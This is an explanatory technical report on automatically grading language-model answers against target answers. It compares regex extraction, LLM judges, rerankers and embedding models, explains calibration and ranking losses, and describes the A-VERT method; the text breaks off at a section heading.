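# Rerankers and judge models as answer checkers, and what their confidence scores mean

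## Grading free-text answers against a target

Most benchmarks for language models are lists of questions with known answers. The model under test writes a response to each question, and a grader decides whether it is right. People grade well but slowly, so a benchmark with thousands of questions and dozens of models to compare needs a program to do it. The program takes the question, the response and the target answer, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as a function of these three texts that returns 1 if the response agrees with the target and 0 if it does not. Developers also use these verdicts as the reward when they train models by reinforcement learning, so a grading error can distort the model itself as well as its score.

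Some benchmarks avoid the difficulty of grading free text by listing options and asking for a letter, but the options themselves can give away the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without showing it the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 10%. Free-text answers remove this shortcut but are harder to grade.

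### One question, five responses

The target answer to the question "In what year did the fighting stop on the Western Front in the First World War?" is "1918". The table shows five possible responses and whether each of three simple string rules accepts them.

| Response | Right verdict | Exact match | Target appears anywhere | Last number in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "Nineteen eighteen." | accept | reject | reject | reject (no number) |
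| Buried answer: "The armistice took effect on 11 November 1918, although the peace treaty did not come until 1919." | accept | reject | accept | reject (finds 1919) |
| Near miss: "1919." | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Refusal: "I can't answer that." | reject | reject | reject | reject (no number) |
| Hedge: "1918 or 1919." | reject | reject | accept | reject (finds 1919) |

Rejecting a hedged answer is a convention, and a grader that gives partial credit can treat it differently. The grader in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) starts from 0.25 for a response that names several candidates and from zero for a refusal. If the target is 1918, the last-number rule rejects "1918 or 1919" only because of the order of the numbers, and it would accept "1919 or 1918".

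Exact match compares two strings character by character, usually after removing capitalization and punctuation. Here it rejects every wrong response but also misses both correct ones. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in 141 real answers that human annotators had judged. Exact match missed 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Looking for the target anywhere in the response reduced the misses to 19 but accepted two wrong answers.

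Graders need to extract the final answer from a longer response before comparing it with the target. They use a regular expression (regex), a search pattern, to find the part that looks like a final answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) showed how much the choice of pattern matters by applying different extraction rules to the same 1,319 responses to school mathematics problems. The model scored 90.37% when taking the last number, 87.87% when taking the number after a prescribed marker, and 54.59% when using a looser search for phrases such as "answer is". The looser search gave a lower score partly because it picked up intermediate arithmetic.

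The rule used to extract answers can also change how models rank. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five such rules to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the smallest ranked first under one rule and last under another. In one response, one rule extracted no answer, while another took the letter C from a unit of measurement and recorded it as option C.

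Patterns also rely on assumptions that can go unnoticed until they fail. According to *ABCD* (2026), the standard code for MMLU-Pro falls back on the last standalone letter from A to J when its other patterns find nothing, so it would count the refusal in the table as option I. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a multilingual mathematics benchmark whose script treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1.

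Stricter patterns can catch hedges, but they can also reject correct answers. *Scientific Agents* (2026) describes rules for a biology benchmark whose strictest form rejects any response that contains a negation, offers alternatives or runs past 15 words. In tests on invented cases, these rules rejected 31 wrong answers and accepted 16 of 17 correct ones. They would reject the buried answer in the table both for its length and for the word "not".

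### Reading option probabilities instead of text

Another approach requires no written answer. The evaluator adds options to the question, say A for 1917, B for 1918 and C for 1919, and reads the log-probability the model assigns to each letter. The letter with the highest log-probability counts as the model's answer. A model inclined to write any of the five responses would be graded only on its preference among the letters.

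That preference is often a poor predictor of what the model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first letter with the written answer on MMLU, the four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they disagreed 51.4% of the time. This model refused to answer any of the questions in the moral scenarios subject, but the probability method still recorded a choice for each one.

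The models in that comparison are old, but newer ones also show large gaps. Using the same weights, Verma got 77.2% on MMLU by reading the generated answer and 21.1% by scoring the first letter after a chat template. The low score reflects a mismatch between the template and the scoring position and is a poor measure of the model's knowledge; on a Mistral model, the two methods differed by only 1.6 points. Chandak and colleagues instead scored the full text of each option, and the verdicts on mathematics problems barely agreed with the correct ones beyond chance (0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Aguirre, Caso and colleagues (2025) note in *A-VERT* that the method also needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which some companies do not provide, and leaves no room for the model to reason before answering.

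### How much regex grading distorts scores

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) measured the damage across 36 open-weight models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks covering multiple choice, extracting an answer from a passage, and mathematics. The models were told to finish with "Final answer:" and their answer, and a regex extracted whatever followed the marker. The grader required an exact match with the target for multiple choice, measured word overlap for passages, and used Math-Verify, which checks whether two expressions are equivalent, for mathematics.

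The reference labels came from a large language model that was given the question, the response and the target. Eleven people checked 3,212 of these labels and agreed with 97.5% of them. Errors at that rate could explain a shift of about a point, but not most of the shifts below.

| Model | Task type | Change in score under regex (points) | Due to extraction | Due to comparison | Average change in rank |
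|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Qwen-3 14B | multiple choice | −19.3 | −0.7 | −18.6 | down 13.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B | multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | passages | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Llama-3 70B | mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |

Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places among the 36 models, almost entirely because the regex extracted answers that then failed to match the target. A plausible cause is that the pattern captures everything after the marker, so "B) 1918" no longer equals "B". By contrast, the regex extracted nothing from 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's responses on MATH, a set of competition problems.

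A fixed correction would not repair this loss, because its size varies: for Qwen-3 32B it was 38.6 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 5.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A somewhat better pattern would not repair it either, since extraction and comparison fail separately. Jo and colleagues replaced extraction with a second call in which the model restates its answer after the word "Answer:", and gained between 1.2 and 5.0 points over the best rule for each model. This improves extraction, but the extracted answer must still be compared with the target.

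### Models as graders

Alternatively, a model can compare the answer with the target. This report calls any model used this way an answer verifier, and there are three main kinds.

- A **reranker** is a model trained to score how relevant a document is to a search query, so that a search engine can reorder its results. Aguirre and colleagues put the response and a candidate answer in those two places and read the relevance score as a sign of a match.
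- A **trained verifier** learns from examples of questions, responses and targets with labels for right and wrong; the encoder that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained is one.
- An **LLM judge** is a general language model with a prompt that tells it to grade. The developers behind *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) chose one over regex for their own evaluations, after comparing both methods with 1,200 human annotations.

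Judge models grade much more accurately when they see the target. Comparing a response with the target is usually easier than working out the right answer. On mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.72 with the correct verdicts when DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, judged responses without the target. With the target in its prompt, its agreement rose to 0.98, and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

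### Similar, matching or true

A verifier's score may be taken as an answer to any of three questions, and they come apart easily.

*Are the texts similar?* A wrong answer can closely resemble its target. "1919" differs from "1918" by one character, and "the fighting did not stop in 1918" shares most of its words with "the fighting stopped in 1918". A correct answer can also look quite unlike its target, as the buried answer shows.

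Whether a response matches the target depends on the question as well as the two texts. The response "November 1918" matches the target "1918" if the question asks for a year, but the response "1918" does not match the target "November 1918" if the question asks for a month. Chandak and colleagues define a match as equivalence to the target in the context of the question.

In their notation, a response is true if it belongs to the set of all correct answers, which is supposed to include the target. Checking whether the response matches the target gives the same result only if the target is right and no different answer would also be correct. They had to discard more than half of the questions in existing multiple-choice tests to get ones that meet both conditions.

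The difference between matching a target and being true is clearest when the target is wrong. If the target in the example were mistakenly "1919", a perfect matcher would accept the false near miss and reject the correct answer, "1918", and its high scores would not reveal the error.

To estimate how common these faults are, Feng and colleagues had annotators look up the facts behind 400 answers from EVOUNA, a public collection of labelled model responses. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct, and about 4% of those marked correct were factually incorrect. In an earlier sample, they found 26 correct answers that the dataset marked as wrong. Judges given only the target answers scored these 26 at an average of 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, while judges also given retrieved evidence scored them at 0.65 to 0.78. Most benchmark graders are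 designed to use only the target answers. The labelling prompt in the regex study, for instance, forbids outside knowledge, so an answer counts as "correct" there if it matches the target.

### Measuring a verifier

A verifier's *confusion matrix* is a table that counts four outcomes: true positives (correct responses accepted), false positives (wrong responses accepted), true negatives (wrong responses rejected), and false negatives (correct responses rejected).

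Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, combines these counts and depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of responses that are in fact correct. In VerifyBench the base rate is 45%, so a program that rejects everything would be 55% accurate. In the regex study, BLEURT, an older neural measure of text similarity, was 80.0% accurate on a hard mathematics competition and 18.4% accurate on a set of easy word problems. The models had solved 19.8% and 81.5% of these problems, so rejecting every response would have been 80.2% and 18.5% accurate.

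Most verifiers first give a response a numerical score, then accept it if the score is at or above a *threshold* and reject it otherwise. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives. To compare verifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers use *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random correct response scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. On the EVOUNA answers, with factual correctness as the standard, Feng and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.584 for exact match, 0.829 for finding the target anywhere in the response, and 0.930 for the best LLM judge that saw only the target answers.

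AUROC depends only on how a verifier ranks responses, while *calibration* depends on the scores' values. A verifier is calibrated if about 90% of the responses it scores at 0.9 are correct, about 60% of those it scores at 0.6, and so on. In the invented example below, two verifiers score 40 responses, 18 of which are correct.

| Responses | Of which correct | Score from verifier A | Score from verifier B |
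|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Both verifiers rank the responses in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.85, but only A's scores can be read as probabilities. At a threshold of 0.5, A accepts 15 correct responses and 5 wrong ones, while B accepts all 40, including 22 wrong ones. Raising B's threshold to 0.9 would give exactly A's verdicts. Someone who read B's scores as probabilities would then expect fewer than one in ten of the accepted responses to be wrong, but the actual rate is one in four.

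Even A's probabilities are accurate only for responses like these. Suppose the next model is much weaker, with only 10% of its responses correct, and A still accepts the same proportions of correct and wrong responses. A's AUROC may stay the same, but only about 29% of the responses it accepts will be correct, down from 75%.

Calibration also carries errors in the labels into the scores. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to adjust the confidence that models had stated in their own answers, and to choose among the adjustments. At an acceptance threshold of 0.8, using the adjusted scores instead of the raw ones meant accepting 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones. Exact match had marked many correct answers as wrong, so the adjustment lowered the scores of such answers. On fresh questions the overall harm was smaller and could have been due to chance, but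 the same thing can happen with any labels that mark many correct answers as wrong.

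## How a reranker turns two texts into a score

In a search engine, a fast method usually picks perhaps a hundred candidate documents, and a slower, more accurate reranker then sorts them. Most rerankers are cross-encoders, which take the query and one document together as input and output one number. An answer grader built on a reranker uses the same number. Its meaning depends on how the model computes it and what the developers trained the model to predict.

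### One pair through a cross-encoder

The usual design follows *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019), which adapted BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to score passages for search. Suppose the query is "When did the fighting stop on the Western Front?" and the passage is "The armistice took effect on 11 November 1918." The reranker scores this pair in three steps.

1. A program splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence: a start marker, the query, a separator and the passage. Nogueira and Cho allowed 64 tokens for the query and 512 for the whole sequence.
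2. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector with a weighted mix of the others. Both texts are in the same sequence, so the vector for "armistice" can take in information from "fighting" and "stop".
3. After the last layer, the start marker's vector reflects both texts. A small final layer, the classification head, turns it into one number.

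*Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (Qiao, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) studied how BERT spreads its attention across the two texts and found that it favours matches between paraphrases. A grader also needs to match paraphrases, because a correct response may be worded differently from the target.

Nogueira and Cho tested their BERT model on MS MARCO, a collection of a million real search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. A query earns 1 point if the model ranks the first relevant passage first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on down to tenth place. The model averaged 0.358, compared with 0.281 for the best earlier system and 0.165 for BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula.

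Many current rerankers start from larger language models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker has versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and accepts about 32,000 tokens (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Qwen3 Embedding*, 2025). A multimodal version followed in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026). The text model is still competitive. In *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026), Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer tested rerankers on ten collections using nDCG, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as relevant documents move towards the top. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Reranker averaged 59.4, and Prism-9B, which is built on a newer Qwen model, averaged 59.0.

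In these language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Qwen3-Reranker's prompt puts the query first, so the document's tokens can draw on the query, but the query's tokens can't draw on the document. Swapping the two texts can therefore change the score, so anyone designing a grader has to decide whether to put the response in the query's place or the document's.

### Encoding each text alone

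An embedding model runs on one text at a time and produces a single vector for it. The usual way to compare two such vectors, u and v, is by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Qwen3-Embedding takes its vector from a marker at the end of the text. The vector has 1,024 numbers in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest.

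Search takes much less computation with this method, because an engine can compute the document vectors once and store them. A new query then needs one run of the model, while a cross-encoder needs a hundred runs to score a hundred candidates. The drawback is that the model compresses each text separately, so the vector for "The fighting stopped in 1918" is the same whether the other text differs from it in the year, the place or the wording.

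Zhang and colleagues used their smallest embedding model to find 100 candidates per query and reordered them with their rerankers. The reranker of the same size raised the average score on English retrieval from 61.8 to 65.8 and on Chinese retrieval from 71.0 to 71.3, but lowered it on code from 75.4 to 73.4. The largest reranker improved all three, to 69.0, 77.5 and 81.2. The advantage was clearer when Aguirre and colleagues compared the two 0.6-billion-parameter models as graders. The reranker's balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct and on wrong responses) was 0.942, and the embedding model's was 0.842.

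### From a vector to a probability

In the older output form, the classification head multiplies the start marker's vector h by a set of learned weights w and adds a constant b. The result is a *logit*, which can be any number. *CoRT* (2020) writes out the next step, which squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

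A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives 0.05.

Qwen3-Reranker has no separate head. Its prompt contains an instruction, the query and the document, and asks whether the document meets the requirements, with "yes" and "no" as the only permitted answers. The model never writes the answer. Instead, the code takes the logits that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token, l_yes and l_no, and computes

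P(yes) = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(l_yes) gives

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(l_no − l_yes)) = σ(l_yes − l_no)

So the yes/no score is also a sigmoid, applied to the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits instead of the head's single logit. It leaves out the probabilities of all other tokens. If the model gave "yes" a 2% chance, "no" a 1% chance and other tokens the remaining 97%, the score would still be 0.67.

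The formula printed by Zhang and colleagues has P(yes) and P(no), rather than the logits, in the exponents. If these were ordinary probabilities, every score would lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The code on Qwen's model card uses the logits.

The card also shows how the same model can return scores on different scales. For the query "What is the capital of China?", one software library gives 5.06 to a sentence that names Beijing and −14.25 to a passage about gravity. These are raw logit differences, which the sigmoid turns into 0.994 and about 0.0000006. A threshold of 0.5 on the raw differences corresponds to a probability of 0.62. *Querit-Reranker* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third scale. It subtracts the probability of low relevance from the probability of high relevance, so scores run from −1 to 1 and an even chance is 0.

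### Training on relevance labels

Developers train a reranker on queries paired with relevant and irrelevant documents. Random irrelevant documents are too easy to reject, because for a query about the armistice, a model can rule out a recipe by topic alone. Developers therefore add *hard negatives*, documents that a search method ranked highly but nobody marked as relevant. Nogueira and Cho took theirs from the top 1,000 BM25 results. Dinzinger and colleagues trained two rerankers on 100,000 MS MARCO queries, each with one relevant passage and 15 hard negatives, seven from BM25 and eight from an embedding-based search.

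Some hard negatives do answer the query, so labelling them as negatives is an error. MS MARCO has only about one passage marked as relevant per query, and annotators did not check all the others. When Zhang and colleagues trained their embedding models, they tried to exclude such errors by not using a text from another training example as a negative if it scored more than 0.1 above the marked document.

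Labels can also come from another model. Zhong and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter embedding model to score the top 100 candidates for each query, then trained their rerankers to reproduce the differences between those scores. A grader built on such a reranker inherits the embedding model's measure of similarity.

### Why a ranking loss leaves the scores free to shift

Training adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. Search needs only the right order, so many developers use a loss that compares the documents for one query with each other. For N documents with logits s_1 to s_N, of which one is relevant and has the logit s_r, the softmax ranking loss is

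L = −log( exp(s_r) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_N)) )

The loss is small when the relevant document's logit is well above the rest. Adding a constant c to every logit does not change the loss. Each exp(s_i) becomes exp(c) × exp(s_i), and exp(c) cancels because it appears in the numerator and every term of the denominator. *RD-Suite* (2023) shows the same thing by rewriting the loss so that it contains only differences between scores. According to *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021), most effective ranking losses have this property.

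If a reranker gives a relevant passage a logit of 3 and an irrelevant passage a logit of 1 for the same query, the loss is log(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.127. A second reranker that gives them logits of 13 and 11 has the same loss, because the difference is still 2, so training doesn't favor either model. Both rank the passages correctly, but the sigmoid turns the first pair of logits into 0.95 and 0.73, and the second into two values above 0.9999. Someone who read these scores as probabilities would conclude that the irrelevant passage is probably relevant in the first case and almost certainly relevant in the second.

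The pairwise loss that Zhong and colleagues use also depends only on differences between scores. Their scores cannot shift far because they stay between −1 and 1, but the loss does not make a score of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of relevance.

### What a yes/no loss adds

A yes/no classification loss is calculated separately for each document, as −log σ(s) for a relevant document with logit s and −log(1 − σ(s)) for an irrelevant one. The table shows the total loss over the two passages for three pairs of logits with the same difference.

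| Logits (relevant, irrelevant) | Softmax ranking loss | Sigmoid scores | Yes/no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 11 | 0.127 | 0.999998 and 0.99998 | 11.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.127 | 0.95 and 0.73 | 1.36 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.127 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.63 |

Of all pairs that differ by 2, the last has the lowest yes/no loss. Adding this loss to the ranking loss therefore determines the scores' actual values as well as the differences between them. Over many examples, the yes/no loss is lowest when σ(s) equals the share of such documents that are relevant, so training with it pushes σ(s) towards the probability of relevance.

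Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on small neural networks that rank documents by numerical features. On one dataset, where only 3.7% of the documents were relevant, the probabilities predicted after training with the softmax loss alone differed from the observed frequencies by 0.956 on average. The model must therefore have given almost every document a probability near 1, much like the pair 13 and 11. Adding the yes/no loss cut the gap to 0.027 and hardly changed ranking quality, which went from 0.684 to 0.686 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

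The two losses are minimized by somewhat different scores. Suppose two documents have an 80% and a 40% chance of being relevant. The yes/no loss is lowest when their logits are 1.79 apart, but the softmax ranking loss is lowest when they are 0.69 apart. Bai and colleagues made the two losses agree by applying the ranking loss to the sigmoid scores instead of the exponentials of the logits, and YouTube adopted the method for its search.

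Dinzinger and colleagues trained their own rerankers with both a softmax ranking loss and a yes/no loss so that P(yes) would be meaningful. Qwen3-Reranker's developers used only a yes/no loss, so its scores should not drift in the way described above. Its probabilities still depend on the training data. If one in 16 training pairs is relevant, as in the recipe of Dinzinger and colleagues, the model learns probabilities suited to data in which about 6% of pairs match, while a grader may work with responses that are mostly correct. Even on web search, Dinzinger and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.26 between the largest Qwen3-Reranker's probabilities and the observed frequencies.

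### When a response takes the query's place

A reranker computes the score the same way when a response replaces the query and a target answer replaces the document. But it was trained on relevance labels, and one text can be relevant to another without giving the same answer.

In the web search data that Dinzinger and colleagues used, a passage counts as relevant if it answers the query. "The fighting stopped in 1918" and "The fighting stopped in 1919" both answer the question of when the fighting stopped, and an annotator who did not check the date could mark both as relevant. A grader must accept one and reject the other. The problem may get worse when a response replaces the question. If the response is the 1918 sentence, the 1919 sentence is on the same subject and shares nearly all its words, so a model trained to find relevant text may well score it highly.

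The input can also leave out the question. Aguirre and colleagues give the reranker only the response and a candidate answer, so the candidate has to include any context needed to compare them.

Long responses create another difficulty, because a reranker may match them to something other than their final answer. This problem also arises in *BioELX* (Wang, Dima and colleagues, 2026), which uses rerankers to match medical terms in a text to database entries. One French sentence says that a low number of red blood cells can cause symptoms such as shortness of breath. When looking for the entry for "shortness of breath", a reranker may prefer "Red Blood Cells", since the sentence mentions both. *BioELX* addresses this by marking the intended term in the query. A response that dates the armistice to 1918 and then mentions the peace treaty of 1919 poses the same problem, because both years are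 relevant to it. But marking the final answer would require extracting it first, which the grader was meant to avoid.

A custom instruction may help. Qwen3-Reranker's default instruction is to find passages that answer a web search query. Aguirre and colleagues replaced it with an instruction to find the document closest in meaning, with emphasis on exact numbers, dates and symbols. It is less clear how far the model follows such a change. FollowIR measures how correctly rankings respond to altered instructions, on a scale from −100 to 100. The three Qwen3 rerankers scored between 5 and 15 on it, while the older rerankers in the comparison scored between −2 and 0. Qwen3's training data may also help, since it includes sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. These could teach the model to separate similar statements that contradict each other.

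Rerankers trained to judge relevance vary widely in how well they compare short statements. In *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026) scored pairs of questionnaire items with twelve cross-encoders and checked how well the scores predicted correlations between 502 people's answers. On English versions of the items, two English rerankers explained at most 3% of the variation. A multilingual reranker from the company Cohere explained 37%, more than any of the seven models trained on similarity ratings. An embedding model with the same base as one of the two English rerankers explained 49%, so reading the texts together doesn't guarantee a better comparison. The test is indirect, since people can answer similar items differently, but the results are a good reason to test a particular reranker before using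 it as a grader.

### Semantic Answer Similarity

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) made one of the early attempts to grade answers with a cross-encoder in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*. Their model was trained on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, not on relevance labels. It takes the target answer and the response, without the question, and returns a similarity score. For the target "40,000" and the response "tens of thousands", it gave 0.55, close to the human rating of 0.5, while exact match and word overlap both gave 0. An embedding model could have cut the running time almost in half by reusing stored vectors for the targets.

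On pairs of English answers with no words in common, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.48 for an embedding model and 0.61 between human annotators. People had written both answers in each pair, and both were supposed to be correct, so the results on 3,658 pairs of a target answer and a model's answer are a better guide to grading. In that set, the correlation was only 0.31 for pairs with no words in common and 0.54 for the rest.

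*Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) later found that the method did poorly on names, where a small difference in spelling can mean a different person. More generally, Aguirre and colleagues point out that the method compares the response only with the correct answer, so a wrong response that closely resembles that answer can still score high.

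## Comparing a response with groups of right and wrong answers

Semantic Answer Similarity returns a score, but someone still has to choose the threshold for accepting a response. A-VERT (Aguirre et al., October 2025) compares the response with both correct and wrong answers, and accepts it only if the closest match is a correct answer.

### The algorithm

A-VERT needs two *target groups*. The correct group contains texts that express the target answer in different words, and the wrong group contains texts that express other answers. A reranker or embedding model compares the response g with each candidate text c and returns a score r(c, g).

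1. Score every candidate in both groups against the response.
2. Take the highest score in each group, S_correct and S_wrong.
3. Divide each by their sum, so that the two normalised scores add up to 1:

   P_correct = S_correct / (S_correct + S_wrong)

   P_wrong = S_wrong / (S_correct + S_wrong)
4. Accept the response if P_correct is larger, and reject it if P_wrong is.

This example uses the question about the year the fighting stopped on the Western Front, with options A (1917), B (1918) and C (1919). The response is the buried answer: "The armistice took effect on 11 November 1918, although the peace treaty did not come until 1919." A-VERT writes each option in five forms, which gives five correct candidates and ten wrong ones. The scores below are invented.

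| Form of the candidate (shown for B) | A, 1917 (wrong) | B, 1918 (correct) | C, 1919 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B : 1918" | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| "The answer is option B: 1918" | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| "Therefore, the correct answer is option B: 1918" | 0.05 | **0.84** | **0.36** |
| The answer, then a list marking each option correct or not | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| The same list, then the answer | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

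The highest scores are 0.84 in the correct group and 0.36 in the wrong group. Dividing each by their sum, 1.20, gives normalised scores of 0.70 and 0.30, so A-VERT accepts the response. The developers treat the gap between the normalised scores, 0.40, as a sign of confidence.

Here are the group maxima for all five responses from the earlier example, again with invented scores.

| Response | S_correct | S_wrong | P_correct | Verdict |
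|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "Nineteen eighteen." | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.80 | accept |
| Buried answer | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.70 | accept |
| Near miss: "1919." | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | reject |
| Refusal: "I can't answer that." | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 | reject |
| Hedge: "1918 or 1919." | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.55 | accept |

The first three verdicts are right for good reasons. The refusal resembles neither group, and A-VERT rejects it only because 0.03 is more than 0.02. The hedge matches both groups well, so small differences in wording decide the verdict.

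Taking the maximum matters because a wrong response usually matches only one of the wrong answers. Suppose a question has ten options, and a response scores 0.95 against one wrong option, 0.05 against each of the other eight and 0.20 against the correct one. The maximum for the wrong group is 0.95, but its mean is 0.15, so a grader that compared means would accept the response. The public code uses the maximum by default, but users can switch to the mean or to the mean of the k highest scores in each group.

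Normalising divides both scores by their sum, which does not change the verdict if the scores are positive but can reverse it if they are negative. For example, a reranker might return raw logits, with a best score of −1 for the correct group and −3 for the wrong group. Their sum is −4, so the normalised scores are 0.25 and 0.75, and the response is rejected although the correct group scored higher. Applying the sigmoid first gives 0.27 and 0.05, which normalise to 0.85 and 0.15. Users therefore need to know which scale the reranker's software returns.

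Two formulas in the A-VERT paper do not fit this procedure as printed. The formula for embedding models is a cosine distance, which falls as two texts become more similar, so taking the maximum would select the candidate least like the response. The documentation of the public code also uses the term "distances", without explaining how the embedding mode calculates them. The published experiment almost certainly used similarities, because A-VERT accepted 82% of correct responses with the best embedding model and would have rejected most of them if it had used distances. The other formula applies the ranking function twice, but the procedure needs it only once for each candidate.

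### Why a wrong group replaces the threshold

With only a correct group, the grader would need a cut-off for S_correct. A cut-off chosen for one reranker may not work for another, because a ranking loss does not fix the overall level of the scores. A-VERT's verdict depends only on which group has the higher best score, so adding the same amount to every score does not change it.

Some responses can also score lower than others overall. A long response may score low against every candidate answer because most of its text is about something else. A fixed cut-off would reject it even if its answer is right. Comparing its scores across the candidates accounts for this.

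This comparison is close to what rerankers learn to do, since A-VERT only has to check which group the top-ranked candidate comes from.

The wrong group also helps catch wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. The response "The fighting stopped in 1919" might score 0.90 against the right answer, "The fighting stopped in 1918", which would pass most cut-offs. But if the wrong group contains the sentence with 1919, the response should score even higher against that sentence, and A-VERT will then reject it.

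Like the threshold, the choice of candidates affects how strict the grader is. Adding a text to a group can raise the group's maximum score but never lower it. A longer list of wrong answers therefore makes the grader stricter, and more wordings of the correct answer make it more lenient.

### Writing the target texts

Most benchmarks supply only a short string or a single letter as the target. A target like "1918" gives a reranker little to compare with a response of several paragraphs. Aguirre and colleagues noticed that chat models tend to explain their answers, so they expanded the targets into sentences that look more like those explanations.

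For open questions, they added two versions of each target. One states the answer and introduces an explanation, and the other begins with "Therefore" and presents the answer as a conclusion. For multiple-choice questions, they added the four longer forms in the table above. The last two imitate a response that checks each option in turn. For option B, the first of these reads: "The answer is the second one, option B. 1918. Let me explain why: Option A. 1917. Is not correct. Option B. 1918. Is correct. Option C. 1919. Is not correct." The version for option C contains the same three years and nearly the same words, so the scoring model has to detect which option the text marks as correct.

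These forms require more computation because a reranker has to process the response with each candidate. Five texts per option make 20 candidates for a four-option question and 50 for a ten-option one. Running an 8-billion-parameter model 50 times takes roughly as much computation as running a 400-billion-parameter model once on the same amount of text. This reduces the method's computational advantage over a large LLM judge. However, Qwen3-Reranker's prompt puts the response before the candidate, so software that caches the computation for this shared beginning can avoid most of the repetition.

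The bAbI benchmark consists of short invented stories with questions that test basic reasoning. Unlike a multiple-choice test, it gives only one target string per question and no wrong answers. Aguirre and colleagues therefore collected every entity that could have been the answer in each task from the program that generates the stories. One task asks who gave an object to someone. If the question is "Who gave the apple to Mary?" and the target is "Fred", the wrong group contains all the other names the program can use in that task. They also turned each name into a statement, such as "Fred gave the apple to Mary".

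These wrong groups are unusually complete because the questions were generated by a program with a fixed vocabulary. Nobody can list every wrong answer to an ordinary open question. If the wrong group for the armistice question contains 1917 and 1919 and a response says 1920, the reranker has to pick the closest of several years that don't match. A-VERT's results on bAbI were therefore obtained under conditions that most free-text benchmarks can't reproduce.

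### A scorer that never sees the question

The reranker's input does not include the question, but the instruction includes checking for doubts about the question or its options. The model can detect such doubts only from the response.

By contrast, the judge prompt that Chandak and colleagues used contains the question, the target and the response, and the judge has to end with a 1 for a match or a 0 for none. Because the prompt includes the question, a judge can reject "1918" when the question also asks for the month. A-VERT would probably accept "1918" if its correct group contained "November 1918" and its wrong group contained "November 1917" and "November 1919", because the response is closest to the correct candidate.

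Expanding the targets restores some of the missing context. "Fred gave the apple to Mary" contains nearly everything in the question, while "Fred" alone would match any response that mentions Fred. The multiple-choice forms include both the letter and the text of the option, so a response that says only "B" can still match.

Leaving out the question may also keep a reranker trained on web search from giving a candidate a high score just because it best answers the question, regardless of the response.

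### The experiment

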